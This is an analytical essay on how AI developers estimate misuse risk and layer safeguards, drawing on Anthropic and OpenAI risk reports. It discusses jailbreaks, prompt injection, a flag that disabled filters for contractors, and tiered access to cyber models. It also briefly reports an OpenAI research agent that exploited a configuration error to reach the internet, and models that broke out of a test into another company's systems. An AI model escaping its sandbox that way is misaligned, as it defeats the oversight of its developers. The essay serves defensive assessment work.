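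For its lower biological threshold, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. Anthropic's higher threshold uses a similar comparison, with the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. Fixing the date prevents the baseline from rising each time another developer releases a dangerous model. But each year, the comparison becomes less informative about what a safeguard would prevent today.

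Competition has nevertheless affected what developers promise. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

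Anthropic's argument may be right about a single company's best choice, but every developer can reason the same way, and the total risk to the public will still rise. An assessor should therefore ask whether anyone can still withdraw or repair the alternative. If it is an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, marginal risk is the better guide to what a safeguard can achieve. If it is a rival's online service, the rival could fix its model too, and absolute risk shows what the two developers could prevent together.

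### Harms too rare to count

The formula works best for harms that happen often enough for an assessor to correct the estimate. If a developer predicts eight serious cyber attacks a year and investigators find thirty, at least one input was wrong. Nobody can correct an estimate for an engineered pandemic this way, and if an assessor simply adds it to the others, it will barely change the total.

Suppose the invented example also includes two expert-backed teams, each with a 0.5 chance of getting past the safeguards and a 0.001 chance of then causing a pandemic. They add 0.001 to the total of 7.5, or about 0.01%. But if the pandemic would kill a million people, those two teams account for 1,000 expected deaths a year, far more than the other four tiers are likely to cause together. The assessor therefore has to weight each harm by its severity, and the result then depends almost entirely on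 the estimated 0.001 chance of causing a pandemic. If the true chance is ten times higher or lower, the expected deaths are 10,000 or 100 a year.

Anthropic tried this kind of calculation for new biological weapons in its August report. According to thezvi, the company put the chance that a given threat actor makes a serious attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. The overall estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

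Multiplying the three ranges gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each threat actor. The overall estimates are ten times as high at both ends, which would be consistent with about ten threat actors. If Anthropic reached them that way, the number of actors affects the overall estimates as much as any of the three probabilities does, and AI might increase that number.

The blogger thinks the figures are too low. He points out that Anthropic itself thinks secret weapons programmes probably exist, and that accidental releases have happened before. He also distrusts arguments that make an event look unlikely by splitting it into several unlikely steps. The steps here aren't independent, because a government or terrorist group is more likely to try if it expects to succeed. If AI doubled each of the chances of an attempt, of success and of use, the overall risk would be eight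 times as high.

A risk can be rated low and still mean large expected damage if the possible harm is great enough. A news story on the August report, carried by Webull, says Anthropic rated the risk from both known and new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the new ones. Anthropic calculates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage each year, and it thinks a new weapon could be at least ten times as damaging. At the upper estimate of 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, the expected damage from such a weapon could be at least twice the COVID-19 figure. Much of this danger would exist without AI, so the calculation doesn't measure Anthropic's contribution.

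The chance that an analysis is wrong can matter more than the estimate it produces. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of an analysis that puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, but thinks the chance is 1 in 100 if the analysis is wrong. The overall estimate is then about 1 in 900, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of error. More precise inputs to the analysis would barely change that figure, but a search for overlooked routes, such as unfiltered platforms, could change it a great deal.

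The opposing worry is that people can justify almost any restriction by inventing a probability of a huge disaster. A critic can always assume a higher death toll, and strict biological filters hinder medical research. Anthropic doubts that a developer could reduce the risk from new weapons to very low levels without blocking so much useful science that society would be worse off.

Thresholds partly avoid the problem because a developer can act on them without agreeing on the probability of disaster. Anthropic takes a preventive approach because, it argues, rare catastrophes give little early warning and few chances to learn from mistakes. The developer still has to decide how much uplift is too much, but it can measure uplift in trials before anyone is harmed. For frequent harms such as fraud and ordinary hacking, the yearly sum works better, and the assessor should revise it as new cases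 appear. If the two kinds of harm were combined, a possible pandemic could be overlooked among many small frauds, or the frauds could look unimportant next to a speculative pandemic, so it is better to assess them separately.

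## Choosing safeguards for each kind of attacker

The yearly estimate of harm depends on how many people try an attack, what share get past the safeguards, and how often a success leads to serious harm. Most safeguards change only one or two of these factors, and each leaves some attackers able to continue.

| Safeguard | Input it mainly changes | Affects most | Barely affects | Cost to legitimate users |
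|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Who succeeds | Casual users without a jailbreak | Anyone with a working jailbreak or an uncensored model | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Input and output filters | Who succeeds | Casual users, low-skilled criminals | Users exempt from the filters; experts whose requests look like normal research | More refusals, dearer answers |
| Monitoring across an account's requests | Who succeeds, what follows | Attackers who need many requests | People who need one answer; people running their own model | Less privacy, mistaken suspensions |
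| Identity checks and tiered access | Who tries | Casual users, low-skilled criminals | Insiders, account thieves, states | Paperwork, delay, exclusion |
| Bug bounties and rapid repair | Who succeeds, and for how long | People who copy public jailbreaks | Attackers who keep a jailbreak to themselves | New refusals after a hasty fix |
| Checks on training data | Who succeeds at data poisoning | Outsiders who plant material on websites | Everyone who attacks the finished model | Loss of some good data |
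| Limits on what an agent may do | What follows | People who use prompt injection | People who want only information | Interruptions, less useful agents |
| Security for model weights | Who succeeds at theft | Organised groups, states, insiders | Everyone who uses the normal interface | Little for customers, much for staff |

The entries are judgements, and the published evidence behind them is very uneven.

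### Refusals and filters

Trained refusals cost little to run because they are part of the model. They stop a person who asks once and gives up, but they do much less against a copied jailbreak like BabidiGhost's. In computer security, it is also hard to train a model to refuse attackers without refusing defenders, because both ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes training models to refuse clear abuse while staying as helpful as possible for defence and education. Many requests could serve either purpose, and the model has no reliable way to tell which.

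The evidence for filters is better. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026) relays the company's own figures and its admission that the filters raised costs, refused more harmless requests and did not stop two kinds of attack. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 23 attempts on average at the 4.4% rate and one or two at the 86% rate. Someone who fails 22 times from one account is much easier to notice, so filters are more useful to a developer that also monitors accounts.

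However, someone who has copied an attack that still works will succeed far more than 4.4% of the time, while someone with no idea where to start will succeed less often. Filters also do little to stop a malicious expert who can describe the work as ordinary science, as Anthropic found with its biological cases.

### Safeguards that work on accounts

Monitoring can catch what a filter misses because it looks at a series of requests. The distillation campaigns against Claude stood out only when Anthropic compared hundreds of accounts. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a similar approach at OpenAI. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for users involved in cyber attacks, biological misuse or distillation, and can combine information from several accounts. When OpenAI detects suspicious cyber activity, it may block the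 answer, pass the request to a less capable model or refer the account for enforcement. Using a weaker model seems sensible in doubtful cases, because a wrongly suspected customer still gets some help.

Monitoring needs time and a pattern to detect, so an attacker who needs only one answer may have it before anyone looks. thezvi argues that this matters even for weapons, because a project may be stuck on a single problem that one conversation could solve. Suspending accounts also does little to stop attackers who have many of them, as Alibaba did.

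Identity checks work earlier, by deterring people who don't want their names attached to what they ask. The evidence for them is mostly indirect, and some of it is unfavorable. The man who breached 14 companies used a stolen agent, and Trim bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4. At that price, getting an ordinary account is hardly an obstacle. Stricter checks would presumably raise the price, but they would also turn away honest people without the right documents or employer.

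Bug bounties and repairs shorten how long an attack works. They help most against people who copy jailbreaks, since a copied text is useless once the developer blocks it and the copier may be unable to adapt it. They help least against a group that finds its own jailbreak and keeps it secret. According to thezvi, Anthropic wants its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. That would also help against secret jailbreaks, and an employee's finding is less likely to be sold.

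### Training data, agents and model weights

The evidence is weakest for checks on training data, because we lack good figures on how many poisoned documents they catch. An assessor should give these checks little credit until a developer plants harmless test documents in its own data and reports how many the checks catch.

Some of the best evidence for limiting what agents can do comes from the victims of attacks. Victims' login codes and connection limits stopped BabidiGhost's agent where the model's own safeguards had failed. Developers can apply the same idea to their own agents. For example, if an agent can read email but can't make payments, an attacker can't get it to pay an invoice by hiding an instruction in a message. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI restricts the files, tools and networks its models can reach, and by default requires employees who use its coding agent to run Auto-Review,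 which judges risky actions and hands them back to the user. Such interruptions annoy people, and they don't protect a user who approves everything out of habit.

Securing the weights protects most of the other safeguards, because a thief can run a stolen model without filters, monitoring or account checks. The measures at RAND's higher security levels are aimed at organised groups and states, and do not stop a casual user with a jailbreak. A developer who releases a model's weights deliberately gives up this safeguard, along with any filter or fix that users can leave out. To argue that the release is safe, the developer has to show that the model would do little harm even if it refused nothing.

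### Why hiding the design helps so little

Hiding a model's architecture, size and training data gives little protection against minimum-knowledge attacks, which work without that information, though a developer may have good commercial reasons for doing so. Secrecy may slow a specialist who wants to build a close copy of the model, but it also makes the developer's claims harder for outside researchers to check.

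Passwords, the text of a jailbreak that has not been fixed, and the questions in a safety test are still worth keeping secret. They pass Kerckhoffs's test because a developer can replace each of them quickly if it leaks.

If secrecy can't keep attackers out and copying is easy, a developer has to expect its safeguards to fail sometimes, so the third input, the chance that a successful attack leads to serious harm, becomes more important. In the invented example with a public jailbreak, halving that chance would cut the total from 7.5 harms a year to 3.75. That reduction would also remain after the next jailbreak, whereas a better filter may lose much of its value once someone gets past it.

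The damage an AI system does depends partly on how fast its developer can stop it. On 20 September 2026, a research agent at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Most of the delay in September came after a person had started checking, so this would have saved little time if nobody gave the order. The system now also alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically if a model reaches the internet, which may be more useful because it doesn't depend on someone deciding to act.

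That incident involved no attacker, but a developer would need to act just as quickly if a customer's agent began following instructions hidden in a web page.

### Eleven months without filters

Safeguards can also fail because nobody switched them on. In its risk report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

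The cause was a flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached a reviewer, and nobody could find it later without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even the less expert attackers Anthropic worries about. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer, someone paid to attack the model. This would have been an unusual minimum-knowledge attack, because the attacker could have avoided the safeguards by getting hired, without needing a jailbreak.

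Losing both safeguards at once is serious even when it affects little traffic. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful requests and monitoring misses 20% of those, so 1% get through undetected. If one flag turns off both safeguards for 1% of traffic, and harmful requests are spread evenly, the share that gets through undetected nearly doubles, to about 2%. The share would be higher still if attackers learned of the exemption and concentrated their requests there.

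Anthropic then searched for misuse by having Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure | 757 | Not part of the reported reading |
| From deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All others | 62 | All 62 |

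The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found a handful of conversations that could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is reassuring about ordinary contractors but less so about the red-teamers. Finding nothing in 30 of 378 transcripts is compatible with about 35 bad ones among the 378. Reading the other 348 would have taken a few people a few days. Anthropic itself also named red-teaming as a way in, and an attacker doing that job would have had a ready excuse for asking alarming questions. The review also depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised harmful requests, including those that an expert had worded innocently.

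Because of this gap, Anthropic raised its February rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapon from very low to low. Anthropic believes that nothing happened, but the increase was right because a rating should reflect what an attacker could have done. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, describes the correction as quiet. In the risk report itself, Anthropic is more concerned about what else might be wrong, and sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

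In one other case, Anthropic confirmed after an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models and had used the models for purposes outside their work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

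Cybersecurity tests were another exception. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had run in such tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses for released models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Anthropic has also asked outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

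All these gaps were in places where the developer trusted the people using the model. thezvi writes that there would be a good chance that someone who claimed to have got past the classifiers had gone around them rather than found a jailbreak. Developers can test for such gaps with little effort. If Anthropic had tested every route weekly with a harmless message that should trigger the filter, it would probably have found this gap within days.

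### OpenAI's layers and its safety cases

OpenAI has always assumed that no single safeguard is enough to stop cyber misuse. In December 2025, it described a combination of access controls, limits on outgoing data, refusal training, monitoring, threat intelligence, a programme against insider threats, and outside experts who try to get through all the defences at once. In the same account, OpenAI admitted that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses".

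OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, extends the idea to the whole life of a model. It describes four layers: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring for problems and responding to them. The company relies on different layers at different stages.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
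|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their ordinary work | Trained behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Trained behaviour, filters and later investigation |

A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it couldn't yet meet its own safety standards. These reviews matter more to an assessor than the list of safeguard layers, because many layers can share the same weakness.

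A developer that sorts its users into stages has to say where contractors, testers and partners belong. Anthropic's contractors, for example, were outsiders, like the public, but their traffic carried a label meant for insiders. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, and most other internal and external uses. This is a large improvement on what it did before July, when its models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but an assessor should still ask for a list of the uses it doesn't monitor.

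OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, these documents would be safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make an equally rigorous case for AI, because each new level of ability brings surprises.

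Those guidelines mainly cover what a model might do by itself during training, so they can't replace a case about misuse, which has to estimate how many people would attack the released model, how much effort they would need and what they would gain. The safety case that Clymer and colleagues wrote for an imaginary developer is closer to what an assessor of threat actors needs. OpenAI's layers would supply the evidence for one part of that case, the share of attackers who succeed.

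### Restricting the strongest models to vetted users

Some abilities are so useful to both attackers and defenders that filters can't separate their requests. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that finding a flaw in system code takes the same reasoning as writing a program to exploit it. For such abilities, a developer can refuse everyone, help everyone, or choose whom to help. The largest developers have taken the third option.

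OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers on 5 November 2026. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced less than a fifth as many. The Linux exploits could give someone with an ordinary login complete control of a machine, so there is a strong case for keeping such a model from the people who got BabidiGhost's toolkit.

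TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August that OpenAI has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, and Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as simulated attacks. GPT-6 Cyber requires Red access plus separate approval, and the customer's staff must sign in through a central system with a second proof of identity, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026). This sign-in requirement is sensible because a stolen account with these privileges would be worth far more than an ordinary one. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. Anthropic's Glasswing programme and Google's Fairwind programme also give vetted defenders abilities that the public versions block.

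The argument for these safeguards depends on time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use the latest models to find and fix weaknesses before models with similar abilities become widely available. Tiered access greatly reduces the number of people who attempt attacks, but almost all of that reduction is among casual users and low-skilled criminals. States may still recruit someone inside an approved company.

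One objection is that safeguards burden people doing legitimate work. Shao notes that the limits on general models can block honest security research, and someone without a suitable employer may struggle to prove good intentions. OpenAI has responded by widening the lower level, letting more organisations and individual researchers test GPT-6 Astra for defensive work through Daybreak Blue. This helps the researchers OpenAI accepts, but a student in a country with few security firms may still have only the blocked version, and OpenAI has little to lose by refusing them.

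Unequal access is a harder problem. O'Shei points out that big companies can afford the compliance work, while the independent volunteers who maintain much of the software those companies depend on can't. Those volunteers also receive a flood of reports from other people's AI tools. Extended use of the model would be expensive for a volunteer too, at the prices TrustList gives of $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. Developers can partly make up for this by giving away the model's results instead of the model. In 2025, OpenAI planned to scan selected non-commercial open-source projects for free with Aardvark, a tool that finds flaws and proposes repairs. Maintainers can use a good patch without access to a dangerous model, but they still need time to check it.

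The head start is worth little if checking and fixing the flaws takes too long, so faster checking would do more good here than stricter vetting. If the Linux maintainers could check and fix 25 of the 588 new flaws a week, they would need about 24 weeks. If an open-weight model with the same ability appeared after three months, roughly 260 flaws would still be open, and every server whose owner hadn't installed the fixes for the others would also be vulnerable.

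This is also the best argument for restrictions when open-weight models are only a few months behind. For each generation of models, a restriction gives defenders those few months to prepare, but the delay is nearly worthless if they don't use it. Biological weapons are different because human vulnerabilities can't be fixed in a few months the way software can, so defenders have to use the head start for slower preparations, such as vaccines.

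A less obvious weakness of tiered access is that attackers can try to jailbreak the public model instead. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI gives the general-purpose GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, Critical, and TrustList reports the same rating for GPT-6 Cyber. The specialised model refuses less and is more skilled at these tasks, but a good jailbreak of the general one would give attackers much of the capability that vetting is meant to restrict. The public model therefore still needs strong filters. Tiered access makes those filters easier to justify, because defenders whom they block can apply to use the specialised model.

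### How much to publish about a weakness

A researcher who finds a jailbreak can help the developer fix it, warn other developers and inform the public. Publishing the jailbreak's full text does all three, but it also gives the attack to every reader. This is riskier than publishing an ordinary software exploit, which usually takes some skill to run.

Software researchers normally report a flaw to the maker first and publish after an agreed period. This practice suits jailbreaks fairly well, but a fix may block one wording of a jailbreak and not others, so the researcher should ask for evidence that variants fail too. Many jailbreaks also work on several companies' models, so reporting to one company can leave the others exposed.

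The usual argument for publishing everything is that developers act only under pressure. Suppose a developer would fix a jailbreak in two weeks if its text were public and in ten weeks if it weren't. Publishing it would expose the model to every attacker for two weeks, while keeping it secret would expose the model for ten weeks only if some attackers already had it. If those attackers did as much harm per week as all attackers would after publication, publishing would be better only if the chance that some already had the jailbreak were above one in five. They would normally do less harm, so the chance would have to be higher still.

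A researcher can usually achieve most of the benefit of disclosing a weakness without publishing the text of the attack. It is enough to report that the weakness exists, which models it affects, what range of requests it unlocks, how much skill it took to find, how little it takes to use, and how long the developer has known. Customers and regulators can act on that information, but a beginner can't use it to mount the attack. If the attack unlocks help with weapons that could kill many people, the working text should probably stay private even after the developer fixes the weakness, because other models may share it.

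Developers face a similar choice about disclosing their own failures. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI investigates any broken safeguard, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses the failure when possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose a case for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. Anthropic published its contractor gap after closing it, partly to get other developers to look for the same fault. The disclosure gave attackers little help because the route no longer existed. thezvi credits the company for revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. Developers will reveal fewer failures if critics punish them more for disclosure than for silence.

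Outside checks reduce the need to rely on AI companies' candour. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not done so by August.

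### A checklist for the developer's case

- Does every kind of attacker in the estimate face at least one safeguard that affects them?
- Do filters and logs run on all traffic, including that of contractors, testers, employees and exempt customers, and how recently did someone test each route?
- Could one setting, account or supplier turn off two safeguards at once?
- Has the developer measured the effort of finding an attack and the effort of copying it, and dated both?
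- How long does it take to get from the first alarm to a full stop, and who can give the order?
- What can an attacker still not do after every safeguard on the model has failed?
- How much honest work do the safeguards block, and where can the people affected go instead?
- What finding would make the developer withdraw its conclusion, and could anyone outside the company discover it?
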